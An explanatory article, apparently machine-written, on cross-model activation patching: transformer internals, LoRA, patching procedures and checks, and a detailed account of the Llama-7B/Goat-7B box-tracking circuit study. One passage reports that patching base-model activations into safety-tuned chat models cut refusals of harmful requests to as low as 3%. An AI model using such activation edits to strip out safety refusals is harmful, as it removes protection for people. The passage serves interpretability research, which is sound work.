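# Patching fine-tuned activations into a base model to find where fine-tuning gains arise

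## Base models, fine-tuned models and activation patching

Fine-tuning is the further training of a language model that has already learned from a large body of text, usually on a smaller and more specialised set of examples. The model before this extra training is the base model, and the model after it is the fine-tuned model. The gain on a task is the fine-tuned model's score minus the base model's. Scores measure the size of the gain but don't identify which internal parts of the model produce it. In cross-model activation patching, a researcher looks for those parts by running both models on the same text, copying selected internal values from one run into the other, and measuring how much of the gain transfers with them.

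Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, introduced the method to explain why fine-tuning on arithmetic made a language model better at tracking objects in boxes. They gave models short descriptions of seven boxes ("The apple is in box F, the computer is in Box Q" and so on), followed by the start of a sentence such as "Box F contains the", which a correct model continues with "apple". Llama-7B, a model with about seven billion weights that Meta released in 2023, chose the right object 66% of the time. Goat-7B, which is Llama-7B after fine-tuning on arithmetic, did so 82% of the time. Liu and Low (2023), in *Goat*, had trained it on about a million generated questions and answers on adding, subtracting, multiplying and dividing whole numbers, which had nothing to do with boxes. The training must have improved something inside the network that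 serves box tracking, and the method is meant to identify it.

### From tokens to a prediction

Llama-7B is a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models. Its computation for one input, called the forward pass, starts by splitting the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A table of embeddings gives each token a vector, which is a list of numbers. A stack of layers then adds to these vectors, and the running sum at each token position is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel because it does no processing of its own and the layers affect one another only through it.

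Each layer holds two kinds of component. Attention heads move information between positions, and each has four weight matrices, called query, key, value and output. At the current position the head multiplies the stream by the query matrix to get a query. At the current and every earlier position it computes a key and a value in the same way. The better a position's key matches the query, the more weight that position gets, with the weights adding up to one. The head then averages the values using these weights, multiplies the average by the output matrix, and adds the result to the stream at the current position. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write the output of one head at position *i* as

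$$\sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, x_j W_V W_O$$

where $x_j$ is the stream at position *j* when it enters the layer and $a_{ij}$ is the attention weight. The queries and keys settle where information comes from, while the value and output matrices settle what the head carries over. In the box example, a head at the last token could put most of its weight on "apple" and bring that word's content to the place where the model needs it.

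The other kind of component is the multilayer perceptron (MLP) block. At each position separately, it multiplies the stream by a matrix, applies a non-linear function, multiplies by another matrix and adds the result back to the stream. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix turns the stream at the final position into one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts these logits into probabilities for the next token.

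*Attention-Guided Layer Selection for Contrastive Decoding in Large Language Models* (2026) lists Llama-7B as having 32 layers with 32 heads each, so the model has 1,024 heads and 32 MLP blocks. Each adds its output to the residual stream, so a researcher can replace one component's contribution with another. Components in later layers take the sum as their input, so a change to an early head alters much of what they compute. An activation is the vector that a component computes at a given position for a given input, so it changes with the input while the weights stay the same.

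A model generates text one token at a time, attending to all the earlier tokens at each step. A token's keys and values don't depend on later tokens, so software stores them in the KV cache instead of recomputing them at every step. Within the network, earlier tokens influence later ones only through this cache. Loos and Eberle (2026) point out in *KV-Cache Patching* that this makes the cache a natural place to look for the effects of fine-tuning. A fine-tuned model might process the prompt differently and so store different keys and values, or it might process the prompt much as before and differ only while it generates the answer.

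### Full fine-tuning and LoRA

In full fine-tuning every weight can change. Training starts from the base model's weights and adjusts them in small steps that make the example answers more probable. The resulting update contains as many numbers as the model itself, which is expensive to compute and to store. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed a cheaper method, low-rank adaptation. It keeps an original weight matrix $W_0$ fixed and learns two thin matrices, *B* and *A*, whose product has the same shape as $W_0$. For an input *x* the model then computes

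$$h = W_0 x + BAx$$

The rank *r*, which is the number of columns in *B* and rows in *A*, is small. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million entries, while *B* and *A* at rank 64 have about 524,000 in total. *B* starts as all zeros, so the model is identical to the base model when training begins. After training, developers can add *BA* to $W_0$ to get a model of the same shape as the base model.

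Liu and Low trained Goat-7B with rank-64 LoRA, applied only to the query, key, value and output matrices of the attention heads. Goat-7B's MLP blocks therefore have the same weights as Llama-7B's, but their activations can differ because the fine-tuned heads give them different inputs. Prakash and colleagues also trained a model on the same arithmetic data without LoRA, and it got the same 82% on the box task, so the gain does not depend on LoRA.

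### Patching within a single model

Activation patching began as a method for one model and two inputs. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain it with the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model completes with "Rome". To find the components that process the landmark, the researcher picks a second prompt that differs only in the landmark, such as "The Louvre is in", and then runs the model three times.

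1. In the clean run, the model processes the Colosseum prompt, and the researcher saves its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, the model processes the Louvre prompt, and the researcher records how strongly it favours "Paris" over "Rome".
3. In the patched run, the model processes the Louvre prompt again, but the researcher overwrites one chosen activation with the one saved from the clean run. The model computes everything downstream of that point afresh.

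A common measure is the difference between the logits for "Rome" and "Paris". If the patched activation carries information about the landmark, the difference moves from its corrupted value towards its clean one. The researcher repeats the patched run for each component of interest.

Patching traces the difference between two runs, so the choice of the other prompt determines what the experiment can detect. Using an Italian version of the Colosseum sentence would pick out the components that respond to the language. Heimersheim and Nanda also give the example of two prompts, one about the country Angela Merkel leads and one about the country Joe Biden leads. Patching between them reveals components that respond to the difference between the two politicians. It misses any component that only establishes that the answer should be a country, because that component does the same thing in both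 runs.

Within those limits, patching provides causal evidence. The patched and corrupted runs use the same weights and input, and the researcher changes a single activation, so any difference in the output must come from that change. A probe, which is a simple classifier trained to predict some property of the input from a model's activations, cannot provide this evidence. According to *Projective Steering of In Situ-Identified Attention Heads Improves Directional Relation Prediction* (2026), a probe tests whether information is decodable, while patching finds where the model processes information that influences its output.

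*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) compared base models with versions further trained as assistants, asking each whether negated statements were true. Probes could recover the truth almost perfectly from every model's activations. Several base models still answered badly, and the further training corrected their answers. Probes alone would have explained almost none of this improvement, because the truth was already decodable from the base models.

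### The same input, different weights

Cross-model activation patching also replaces activations in one run with those from another, but the two runs use the same prompt and different weights. To explain a gain from fine-tuning, the researcher treats the fine-tuned model's run as the clean run and the base model's run as the corrupted one. According to *Specialist Mediators* (Asiaee, 2026), patching between two inputs shows which places in a network carry the effect of a change in the input, while patching between two models shows which components carry the difference in performance.

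Comparing two models on the same prompt is useful when changing the prompt may change the task itself. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) face this problem in *Weight Patching* because they study instruction following, where creating a corrupted prompt means changing the instruction. But comparing models gives the researcher less control. In ordinary activation patching, the researcher chooses which difference to trace by pairing prompts carefully, whereas training determines how two models differ, and that difference may include much besides the skill in question. Sun and colleagues do not assume that their models differ only in the capability they study. The researcher therefore has to isolate the skill through the choice of task and score.

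An activation from one network may not be meaningful in another, even if its shape fits. A base model and its fine-tuned version have the same number of layers and heads and the same vector sizes, so a vector from, say, the third head of layer 21 fits the same slot in the other model. The head in that slot also has the same training history in both models up to the start of fine-tuning.

Patching also requires the two models to share coordinates, which is harder to ensure. Elhage and colleagues note that the residual stream has no privileged basis, so rotating the whole space and adjusting every matrix that interacts with it would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. Two models trained from separate random weights could therefore perform the same computation with vectors that are useless in the other model. A fine-tuned model avoids this problem, at least at first, because it starts with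 the base model's weights and therefore has the same activations. It then moves away from them over a fairly short course of training. *LLaMA* (2023), the paper that introduced the Llama models, reports 1.0 trillion tokens of pretraining for the 7B model, while Goat-7B was fine-tuned in a single pass over a million arithmetic examples. Goat-7B also keeps Llama-7B's MLP blocks and unembedding matrix, which helps preserve the shared coordinates because these components would stop working properly if fine-tuning had rotated the residual stream.

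There is direct evidence from other models that fine-tuned models inherit directions from their base models. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) searched the activations of Gemma 2, a family of models from Google, for directions that distinguish familiar names from unfamiliar ones. They used sparse autoencoders, which break an activation down into a few directions from a large learned dictionary, that Google had trained on the base model. When they added the "unfamiliar" direction to the residual stream of the fine-tuned chat model, the version with two billion weights refused almost every question about people, films, songs and cities it did not know. The effect was weaker in the nine-billion version and in Llama 3.1 8B. The base model's direction therefore kept much of its meaning after fine-tuning, though how much varied between models. Prakash and colleagues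 likewise treated compatibility as an open question, since the fine-tuned models might have encoded the same information in other directions or at another scale. In some later experiments, the spliced activations disrupted the model that received them.

### New machinery or stronger old machinery

The method grew out of a disagreement about what fine-tuning does. It might create new mechanisms, so that Goat-7B tracks boxes with a different circuit (a small set of connected components that performs a task) from Llama-7B's. Or it might strengthen existing mechanisms, so that the same components do the same jobs better. The superficial alignment hypothesis, a well-known view of post-training that Laubrock traces to a 2023 paper by Zhou and colleagues, is closer to the second account. According to this hypothesis, a model learns what it knows in pretraining, and later training mainly teaches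 it format and style. A gain in box tracking from training on arithmetic is harder to attribute to format or style, which is partly why the case is worth studying.

The two accounts lead to different expectations about patching. If existing heads now produce better output, the base model's later layers should benefit from it, because they already use those heads' output. If the gain depends on new components, their output may lie along directions that nothing later in the base model uses. Patching it in would then achieve little, even if it matters a lot in the fine-tuned model. A failed patch is only weak evidence for new components, though, because a mismatch between the two models' coordinates would also make it fail. A successful patch close to the output may be little evidence for either account, because the activation there may already contain the finished answer. The base model then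 only has to pass that answer to its unembedding matrix, however it was produced.

Prakash and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning had mostly strengthened an existing circuit, with some components added. This doesn't settle how widely the improvement is distributed, which is Asiaee's central question. Fine-tuning may have changed a few components that route information, redistributed the computation broadly, or mainly adjusted the calibration of the output. Even a gain that comes entirely from existing components can be spread over hundreds of them, so that patching only a few would recover little of it.

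## The patching procedure step by step

Cross-model activation patching needs two models with the same architecture, a text, and a list of activations to overwrite. The donor model supplies activations, and the recipient model receives them during its run. Prakash and colleagues used the fine-tuned Goat-7B as the donor and its base model, Llama-7B, as the recipient to test whether the outputs of certain attention heads were enough to produce the fine-tuning gain. Reversing the roles tests whether the fine-tuned model relies on its own activations. The steps for one input are as follows.

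1. Choose a task on which the two models score differently. If the gain is close to zero, there is nothing to locate.
2. Convert the input to tokens and run the donor on them, storing its activation at each chosen site. A site is one component or layer at one token position.
3. Run the recipient on the same tokens. When the run reaches a chosen site, overwrite the recipient's activation with the stored one.
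4. Let the recipient compute everything downstream of the site afresh, with its own weights.
5. Score the output exactly as for the two unpatched models.

The researcher then averages the scores over many inputs and works out what share of the gain came back, which is the recovery.

The patch pairs activations by position, so the two models' inputs must match token for token. This takes care when the fine-tuned model is a chat model, which expects special marker tokens around the user's message. Sharma and Trivedi (2026), in *Representational Inertia*, gave both models the prompt in the recipient's chat format, even when the donor was a base model without chat training.

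Write $S$ for the set of chosen sites and $a_S^{\text{ft}}(x)$ for the fine-tuned model's activations there on input $x$. The hybrid run, meaning the recipient's forward pass after the replacement, is then

$$M_{\text{base}}\big(x \mid \mathrm{do}(a_S := a_S^{\text{ft}}(x))\big)$$

The do-operator comes from causal inference, where it means setting a variable to a value instead of letting its usual causes determine it. Asiaee uses it here by treating the forward pass as a causal model whose variables are the activations. Under this notation, every site in $S$ takes its stored value, even when the sites are in different layers. If a researcher patches one head in layer 10 and another in layer 20, the second head's output is the donor's regardless of the first patch. The first patch can affect the answer only through routes that avoid the second head.

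In pseudocode:

```
function CMAP(donor, recipient, tokens, S):
    saved = empty table
    run donor on tokens; at each site s in S:
        saved[s] = activation at s
    run recipient on tokens; at each site s in S:
        activation at s = saved[s]
        carry on from the new value
    return recipient's logits
```

Code implements patching with hooks, which are functions that run whenever a chosen part of the network produces its output. A hook can copy that output or replace it. Prakash and colleagues published a notebook that runs their experiment with baukit, a library for this purpose.

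### Where to patch

The patching site determines how much of the computation comes from the fine-tuned model and which of the base model's weights act first on the patched activation.

| Site | What the patch replaces | What the recipient applies to it next |
|---|---|---|
| Head, before output projection | The head's weighted average of values | Its own output matrix for that head |
| Head, after output projection | The head's term in the residual stream | The MLP block of the same layer, then later layers |
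| MLP output | The block's term in the residual stream | The next layer |
| Residual stream after layer *l* | The whole running sum | Layer *l* + 1 |
| KV cache | Keys and values of earlier tokens, in every layer | The current token's queries |
| Selected directions | A few coordinates of one of these vectors | The same as for the full vector |

The first two rows can give different results. Let $z$ be a head's weighted average of values, before multiplication by its output matrix $W_O$. Patching before the projection adds $z^{\text{ft}} W_O^{\text{base}}$ to the base model's residual stream, while patching after it adds $z^{\text{ft}} W_O^{\text{ft}}$. The two are equal if fine-tuning did not change $W_O$. In Goat-7B it did, because the LoRA update covered the output matrices.

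Asiaee measured how much of the gain patching before the projection can miss. He trained a small transformer, then fine-tuned only three of its heads, changing all four matrices in each. Patching even the best set of three heads before the projection recovered just 71% of the gain, because the base model still applied its own output matrices after the patch. In a simpler linear model with no changed weights after the patch, patching the altered parts recovered the whole gain. If patching before the projection recovers only part of the gain, some of the change may therefore be in $W_O$.

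Researchers often patch a head's output before the projection anyway, because it is more practical. Most software multiplies the outputs of all the heads by one large matrix at once, so a head's own term in the stream never appears as a separate vector. To patch after the projection, researchers have to compute that term in both models and add the difference to the attention output, as Asiaee did in his language models. Patching keys and values instead is awkward in many newer models, where several heads share one set, because changing the set would affect every head in the group. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026), which patches within a single model, avoids this problem by working on each head's output before the projection. Its patches replace the recipient's vector, since adding the donor's vector to it would count the head twice.

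An MLP patch usually replaces the block's whole output. Even when the patch succeeds, fine-tuning may not have changed the block itself, since Goat-7B and Llama-7B have the same MLP weights but can produce different MLP outputs. At every site in the table, an activation from the fine-tuned model carries the effects of whatever fine-tuning changed upstream, so some researchers also replace weights.

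A residual-stream patch is much broader than a component patch because it copies the sum of everything the donor has computed so far at that position. *Alignment is Localized* (2025) swaps each layer's hidden states, one layer at a time, between a base model and a version tuned on human preferences.

In KV-cache patching, the donor supplies the keys and values of earlier tokens in every layer, while the recipient computes the current token's own stream. This separates the processing of earlier tokens from that of the current one. Some architectures have no KV cache in most of their layers. In 24 of the 32 layers of Qwen3.5-4B, a fixed-size state summarises all the previous tokens, so Loos and Eberle transferred that state instead. In those layers, they could not choose individual positions to patch, only the point up to which the donor had processed the text.

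A researcher can also transfer only part of a vector. Suppose the columns of a matrix $U$ are perpendicular vectors of length one that span the directions of interest. The patch is then

$$h_{\text{base}} \leftarrow h_{\text{base}} + U U^{\top} (h_{\text{ft}} - h_{\text{base}})$$

The result matches the fine-tuned model along those directions and the base model along all others. Researchers can use this to test a specific idea about what the vector encodes.

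Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, ran such a test on Llama-3.1-8B with questions like "What month is four months after June?" LoRA fine-tuning raised accuracy from 36.3% to 71.9%. Earlier work had found that the model represents the numbers in these questions partly as positions on circles, and fine-tuning made the circles cleaner. To test whether the cleaner circles caused the gain, Todd and colleagues copied only the 14 coordinates that place the starting month and the number of months to add on their circles. Accuracy reached just 37.3%, and copying the same number of random directions did no better. They recovered most of the gain by copying the 16 directions along which the two models' activations differed most. The improvement was therefore present in the fine-tuned activations, but mostly outside the directions that the researchers could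 interpret. The second result is weak evidence of what those 16 directions encode, since Todd and colleagues chose them only for the size of the difference.

For any of these sites, the researcher must also choose the token positions. Prakash and colleagues patched each group of heads only at the token where that group acts, such as the last token of the prompt. Laubrock divided the prompt into the text, the instruction and the tokens after the text, and swapped the residual stream in one part at a time at 12 layers. Patching a single position leaves the recipient's own activations at every other position, and later attention heads can still use them. A weak effect at one position may therefore mean only that the same information was available at other positions.

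### A full residual-stream patch is a hybrid of layers

Replacing the residual stream at every position has a simple equivalent. Let $T_d^{(k)}$ be the donor's *k*-th layer and $T_r^{(k)}$ the recipient's, with the embedding table counted as part of layer 1. In a model of $L$ layers, a patch after layer *l* puts the donor's stream

$$T_d^{(l)} \circ \dots \circ T_d^{(1)}(x)$$

in place of the recipient's. Layer *l* + 1 computes its queries, keys and values from the stream it receives, and its MLP block also takes its input from there. Nothing else connects it to the layers below. The recipient's first *l* layers therefore have no influence on the output, and the stream after the last layer is

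$$T_r^{(L)} \circ \dots \circ T_r^{(l+1)} \circ T_d^{(l)} \circ \dots \circ T_d^{(1)}(x)$$

The patched run computes what a single model would if it had the donor's first *l* layers and the recipient's remaining ones. Sharma and Trivedi state this equivalence, which holds only if the patch covers every position. If one position keeps the recipient's residual stream, the heads in layer *l* + 1 can attend to it, and the recipient's early layers regain some influence.

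Patching the full residual stream at two layers is the same as patching it at the later one, because the second patch erases the first. Instead of storing and overwriting activations, the researcher can copy the donor's early layers into the recipient, which gives an ordinary model that takes no extra compute to run. This shortcut does not work for a single head. Copying its weights into the base model would give the fine-tuned head the base model's inputs, whereas an activation patch supplies the output the head computed from the fine-tuned model's inputs.

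Even a patch after the last layer does not always make the recipient's output match the donor's, because the final normalisation and the unembedding matrix still belong to the recipient. In one pair of models, Laubrock used the base model as donor and exchanged the stream at all positions in layers 24 to 32, which restored only part of the base model's behaviour. He points out that the two models differ in their final normalisation and unembedding matrix.

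### When the model writes more than one token

The answer in the box task is one word, so a single hybrid forward pass produces it. For longer answers, the researcher must choose whether to patch only the prompt or each new token as well. If only the prompt is patched, the recipient generates the answer from it without further patching. To patch new tokens too, the researcher must run both models at every step, with the donor processing each token the hybrid has just generated.

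Patching the generated tokens as well as the prompt can reverse the result. Sharma and Trivedi patched residual-stream activations from base models into their safety-tuned chat versions, then counted how many of 100 harmful requests the patched models refused. The chat version of Llama-2-7B kept refusing at every depth when they patched only the prompt, but refusals fell to 3% from layer 15 onwards when they also patched the generated tokens. For Tülu-3-8B, a fine-tuned version of Llama 3.1, the refusal rate at layer 28 was 72% with prompt-only patching and 34% with both.

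Part of this gap arises because a transformer reuses the keys and values it computed for earlier tokens. A stream patch after layer *l* alters them only in the layers above *l*. In the layers up to *l*, a newly generated token still attends to the recipient's unpatched keys and values for the prompt. The deeper a prompt-only patch is, the fewer layers it affects, and after the last layer it can change only the first token of the answer. Prompt-only results at deep layers are therefore weak evidence that the prompt does not matter. This can't fully explain the Llama-2 result, though, since at layer 15 more than half of the layers still read patched keys and values.

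KV-cache patches don't weaken in this way, because they cover every layer. Loos and Eberle compared three versions, in which the donor supplied the cache for all prompt tokens except the last, for the whole prompt, or for the whole prompt and the generated tokens. In the third version, the donor's keys and values for a new token enter the cache only after the recipient has generated that token. The recipient therefore still uses its own weights to generate every token, even though the cache for all earlier tokens comes from the donor.

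The researcher must also decide who writes the answer. In free generation the hybrid does, and a rule or a judge then scores the text. In teacher-forced scoring the researcher supplies a fixed answer and measures the probability that the hybrid gives each of its tokens, with the preceding correct tokens in view. *Alignment is Localized* uses two fixed answers per prompt and takes the difference in log-probability between the preferred one and the rejected one:

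$$\Delta \log p = \log p(y^+ \mid x) - \log p(y^- \mid x)$$

Teacher forcing takes little compute, since one pass scores the whole answer, and it keeps the text identical across all runs. It can also detect changes that barely show in free generation. Asiaee fine-tuned Pythia-410M, a small open model, on school mathematics problems. The share of problems the model solved rose only from 2.0% to 3.5%, too little to divide among 408 components. But the average log-probability of a token in the reference solutions rose by 1.21, which corresponds to more than tripling the probability.

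The drawback of teacher forcing is that it hides how an early mistake can spoil the rest of a freely generated answer, because the model receives the correct next token whatever it predicted. Loos and Eberle used a teacher-forced measure to follow the effect of a patch token by token, but they caution that it does not directly show whether the behaviour appears when the model generates freely. For their main results, they let the hybrids generate freely and sampled 20 answers to each prompt.

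### Checking that the patch works

A basic test of the code is to use one model as both donor and recipient. The stored activations then equal the ones they overwrite, so for every set of sites

$$M\big(x \mid \mathrm{do}(a_S := a_S(x))\big) = M(x)$$

Loos and Eberle call this a null intervention. Rounding can leave tiny differences in the logits, but a changed score means a bug. For instance, the code may have stored a vector before a normalisation step and written it back after that step, or padding may have shifted the positions between the two runs.

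The self-patch misses any error that affects both storing and writing activations. If the code uses layer 20 for both when the researcher meant layer 21, the output stays the same and the test passes. This mistake is easy to make because numbering conventions differ. Sharma and Trivedi count layers from one, so layers 6 to 8 in their results are layers 5 to 7 in the numbering used by the developers of one of their models. The self-patch also can't detect that the donor is the wrong model, such as one whose LoRA weights were never switched on.

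A second test uses two different models and relies on the equivalence between patching the whole stream and building a hybrid of their layers. Goat-7B and Llama-7B share their final normalisation and unembedding matrix, so patching Goat-7B's whole stream into Llama-7B after layer 32 must reproduce Goat-7B's logits. Patching after an intermediate layer must give the same result as copying Goat-7B's layers up to that point into Llama-7B and running the hybrid model.

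Even when the code is correct, activations from another model can disrupt the recipient. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) includes a control for this in an arithmetic experiment. The experiment patches a short stretch of the residual stream between two checkpoints, using pairs of problems that differ in whether a one is carried into the current digit. The measure is the effect of patching from the problem with the opposite carry, minus the effect of patching from the same problem. Disruption caused by crossing between checkpoints should largely cancel out. The experiment had only 15 usable pairs, and its results are exploratory. Most cross-model studies can't use this control, because the effect of the same-input patch is what they are trying to measure.

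## The entity-tracking study of Llama-7B and its fine-tuned versions

Prakash and colleagues patched activations between models only in the last part of their study. They first worked out which heads Llama-7B uses to track boxes, what those heads do, and whether the fine-tuned models use the same ones. They used these results to choose which activations to patch. The results are also much of their evidence that fine-tuning enhances an existing mechanism.

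Prakash and colleagues adapted the task from a dataset by Kim and Schuster, who had found that models trained on code are better at keeping track of objects. There are seven boxes, each labeled with a random letter and holding one object, so choosing among the objects at random would be right 14% of the time. Nothing moves between boxes. The original descriptions had the same word order as the question ("Box F contains the apple"), so a model could answer by finding the longest matching stretch of text and copying the next word. They reversed the word order of the descriptions ("The apple is in Box F") to remove this shortcut. They also used only objects whose names are single tokens.

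The researchers tested Llama-7B and three fine-tuned versions of it, Goat-7B, FLoat-7B and Vicuna-7B, on 500 prompts. Goat-7B and FLoat-7B, which the researchers had trained without LoRA, both scored 82%. Vicuna-7B, fine-tuned on conversations that users had shared online, scored 67%, and Llama-7B scored 66%. With 500 prompts, each score has a standard error of about two percentage points, so Vicuna-7B's lead over Llama-7B could easily be chance. Vicuna-7B had no clear gain to locate, and the patching experiment covers only Goat-7B and FLoat-7B.

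### Finding the circuit in Llama-7B

Prakash and colleagues searched for the circuit with path patching, a finer version of activation patching. An ordinary patch changes a head's output for every component that comes later. A path patch changes it only for one chosen later component, so it tests a single connection. The replacement activations came from a second prompt with different objects, different box labels and a different question. For each connection, they compared the probability of the correct object before and after the patch:

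$$\text{score} = \frac{p_{\text{patch}} - p_{\text{orig}}}{p_{\text{orig}}}$$

A score of −0.5 means disrupting this one connection halved the probability of the correct answer. The researchers worked backwards from the output, using 300 prompts.

1. They scored the direct path from every head to the logits. The heads with the most negative scores became Group A. These heads act at the last token and attend mainly to the correct object, such as "apple".
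2. They then looked for heads with a strong effect on Group A. Group B also acts at the last token, but attends to the box letter in the question. Its output feeds into Group A's queries, so it influences where Group A attends.
3. Group C acts at the box letter in the question and attends to the same letter in the earlier description. Group B reads the result through its values.
4. Group D acts at the letter in the description and attends to the words around it, such as "the apple is in". Group C reads its output in the same way.

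When the model runs, information therefore passes from D to C to B to A.

Path patching ranks heads but doesn't determine how many belong in the circuit. Prakash and colleagues started with 90 and removed those that added less than 1% to the circuit's accuracy, even when some similar heads were left out. This left 72: 40 in Group A, 7 in B, 20 in C and 5 in D. Each of the 72 is a head at one token position, and four heads appear in more than one group, so the circuit contains 67 different heads. In their conference talk, they put the number of possible head-and-position pairs at 55,296, so the circuit uses about 0.13% of them.

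To test whether these heads were enough, Prakash and colleagues replaced the output of every other head with its average over many prompts, which removes the head's information about the particular prompt. They left all the MLP blocks in place because they were studying how information moves between tokens. Llama-7B still scored 66%. Ten random circuits with the same number of heads at each position averaged almost zero, below the 14% expected from guessing among the objects, presumably because a model with most of its working heads disabled rarely names any of the objects. This makes the random baseline easy to beat, but matching the full model's accuracy with so few heads is still strong evidence that they can do the task.

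However, the circuit doesn't include every head that can help. When Prakash and colleagues disabled all of Group A, accuracy fell to 19% in the full model and to zero with only the circuit running. When they disabled Group B, it fell to 23% and 2%, respectively. Llama-7B must have other heads that can do some of the same work, though they may become active only when the usual ones are disabled.

### Working out what the heads carry

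Attention patterns show where a head gets its information but not what it passes on. Group A might copy the object itself, and Group B might carry the box letter, the object's name or its location. To distinguish these possibilities, Prakash and colleagues used desiderata-based component masking (DCM), which copies activations from one prompt into the same model's run on another. They designed the two prompts so that each possibility would lead to a different answer.

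Suppose the task is shortened to three boxes. In the receiving prompt, a document is in Box X, a pot is in Box Y and a cross is in Box Z, and the question is about Box X. Without patching, the model answers "document". In the prompt that supplies the activations, a book is in Box A, a cup is in Box B and a computer is in Box C.

| What the heads may carry | Question in the supplying prompt | Answer after the patch if they carry it |
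|---|---|---|
| The object | What is in Box B? | "cup", although the receiving prompt has no cup |
| The box label | What is in Box Y? | "pot", the object in the receiving prompt's Box Y |
| The object's position | What is in Box C? | "cross", the third object in the receiving prompt |

When patching produces "cross" in the position test, the heads must have carried something about the object's place in the list. Carrying the object itself would have produced "computer", and carrying the label could not have produced "cross" because the receiving prompt has no Box C.

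Heads may work together, so testing them one at a time could miss their combined effect, while testing every combination would take too long. DCM instead uses gradient descent to learn a mask with one number per head that determines whether to patch it. Training raises the logit of the expected answer while penalising masks that patch many heads. Prakash and colleagues trained one mask for each group and each possibility on 1,000 examples, then tested the selected heads on new examples.

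All 40 heads in Group A carried the object, so they were named Value Fetchers. In Group B (the Position Transmitters), 5 of the 7 heads carried the object's position, as did 14 of the 20 in Group C (the Position Detectors). The heads in Group D did not respond clearly to any of the three tests. They were named Structure Readers because of where they attend, but their function could not be established.

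Llama-7B therefore answers mainly by passing forward the position of the right object, rather than by storing "apple" at the box letter and passing that forward. The Value Fetchers use the position to attend to the object and copy it. A separate test supported this account. Prakash and colleagues blocked the last token from attending to selected earlier tokens and found that it had to attend to the question's box letter in the early layers and to the object itself in the later ones.

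What counts as a position is less clear. With unrelated text added to the start of the supplying prompt, the Position Transmitters still produced the expected answer 35% of the time, but with another box added there, the rate fell to 25%. Prakash and colleagues suspect that the model counts box descriptions from the beginning of the text instead of counting tokens. Even 35% is far from full control of the answer, so the heads' names describe their main roles in an approximate account of the mechanism.

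### The same heads after fine-tuning

Prakash and colleagues then ran the Llama-7B circuit in each fine-tuned model, keeping the same heads and replacing the outputs of the others with their average values. They also repeated the circuit search in Goat-7B and FLoat-7B and tested the resulting circuits in all four models.

| Model | Full model | Llama-7B's circuit | Goat-7B's circuit | FLoat-7B's circuit |
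|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.69 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| Goat-7B | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| FLoat-7B | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.82 |

They summarised these results with faithfulness, the circuit's accuracy divided by the full model's. The Llama-7B circuit had a faithfulness of 1.00 in Llama-7B, 0.97 in Vicuna-7B, 0.89 in Goat-7B and 0.88 in FLoat-7B. The heads that Llama-7B uses for the task therefore still account for most of the accuracy after fine-tuning.

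These figures make the circuit's share of the gain look larger than it is, because faithfulness is a share of the model's total accuracy. A circuit in Goat-7B that scored 66%, no better than Llama-7B, would already have a faithfulness of 0.80. The Llama-7B circuit scored 73% in Goat-7B, so it accounted for 7 points of the 16-point gain over Llama-7B. In FLoat-7B, the circuit scored 6 points above Llama-7B. More than half of the gain therefore required heads outside the original circuit.

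Prakash and colleagues found circuits of 175 heads each in Goat-7B and FLoat-7B, again counting a head twice if it appears at two positions. They describe each circuit as roughly a superset of the Llama-7B circuit and conclude that fine-tuning inserted additional components. In each circuit, 54 of Llama-7B's 72 heads appear in the same group as before. All five Structure Readers remain, but only 27 of the 40 Value Fetchers do.

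Five of the 13 missing Value Fetchers appear among Goat-7B's Position Transmitters, which also act at the last token. One of them, head 13 in layer 15, changed groups in the same way in FLoat-7B. These heads may have changed roles, but the lists alone aren't proof, because path patching identified the groups and only 15 of the 28 heads in Goat-7B's Position Transmitter group passed the DCM test for carrying position.

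The difference in circuit size is also weak evidence that fine-tuning added heads. Prakash and colleagues started with the top 90 heads for Llama-7B but the top 200 for each arithmetic model. They then removed unhelpful heads, which cut the Llama-7B list by 20% and the arithmetic models' lists by 12.5%, so most of the difference between the final counts of 72 and 175 came from the sizes of the starting lists. The tests with disabled groups had also shown that Llama-7B had useful heads outside its 72-head circuit.

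Goat-7B's circuit scored 77% when run in Llama-7B, while Llama-7B's own circuit scored 66%, so some of the heads that Goat-7B's circuit adds must already have been useful for the task before fine-tuning. This is the best evidence for the view that fine-tuning strengthened existing components, even though the circuit looks much larger afterwards.

That 77% is also 11 points above the full Llama-7B model's score, although the circuit contains no weights or activations from Goat-7B. Prakash and colleagues suspect that some heads in Llama-7B make the correct object less likely, so averaging them out raises the score. If so, some of Goat-7B's gain may come from weaker interference instead of better tracking. FLoat-7B's circuit raised Llama-7B to only 69%, so the effect depends heavily on which heads remain active.

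Prakash and colleagues also repeated the DCM tests in the fine-tuned models, using the heads they had selected in Llama-7B, and found that the heads kept their roles. The position heads performed about as well in Vicuna-7B and Goat-7B as in Llama-7B, and better in FLoat-7B. The Value Fetchers improved in all the fine-tuned models, and Goat-7B's were about 20% better at retrieving the object than Llama-7B's. But Vicuna-7B's accuracy on the box task hardly changed, so better performance by a group of heads in these tests is not enough to explain a gain, which is why the patching experiment was needed.

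### Patching the fine-tuned heads into Llama-7B

For the cross-model experiment, Prakash and colleagues copied activations from Goat-7B into Llama-7B, one group of heads at a time, and measured Llama-7B's accuracy. They then did the same with FLoat-7B as the donor. They took the groups from the donor's 175-head circuit, not from Llama-7B's. Within each group, they patched only the heads that had passed the DCM test for the group's main role, except that they patched all the Structure Readers because they did not know what that group does.

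| Group | Heads patched from Goat-7B | Heads patched from FLoat-7B | Effect on Llama-7B's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value Fetchers | 56 | 60 | Rises to the fine-tuned model's level |
| Position Transmitters | 15 | 13 | Rises by part of the gain |
| Position Detectors | 18 | 22 | No improvement reported |
| Structure Readers | 39 | 38 | No improvement reported |

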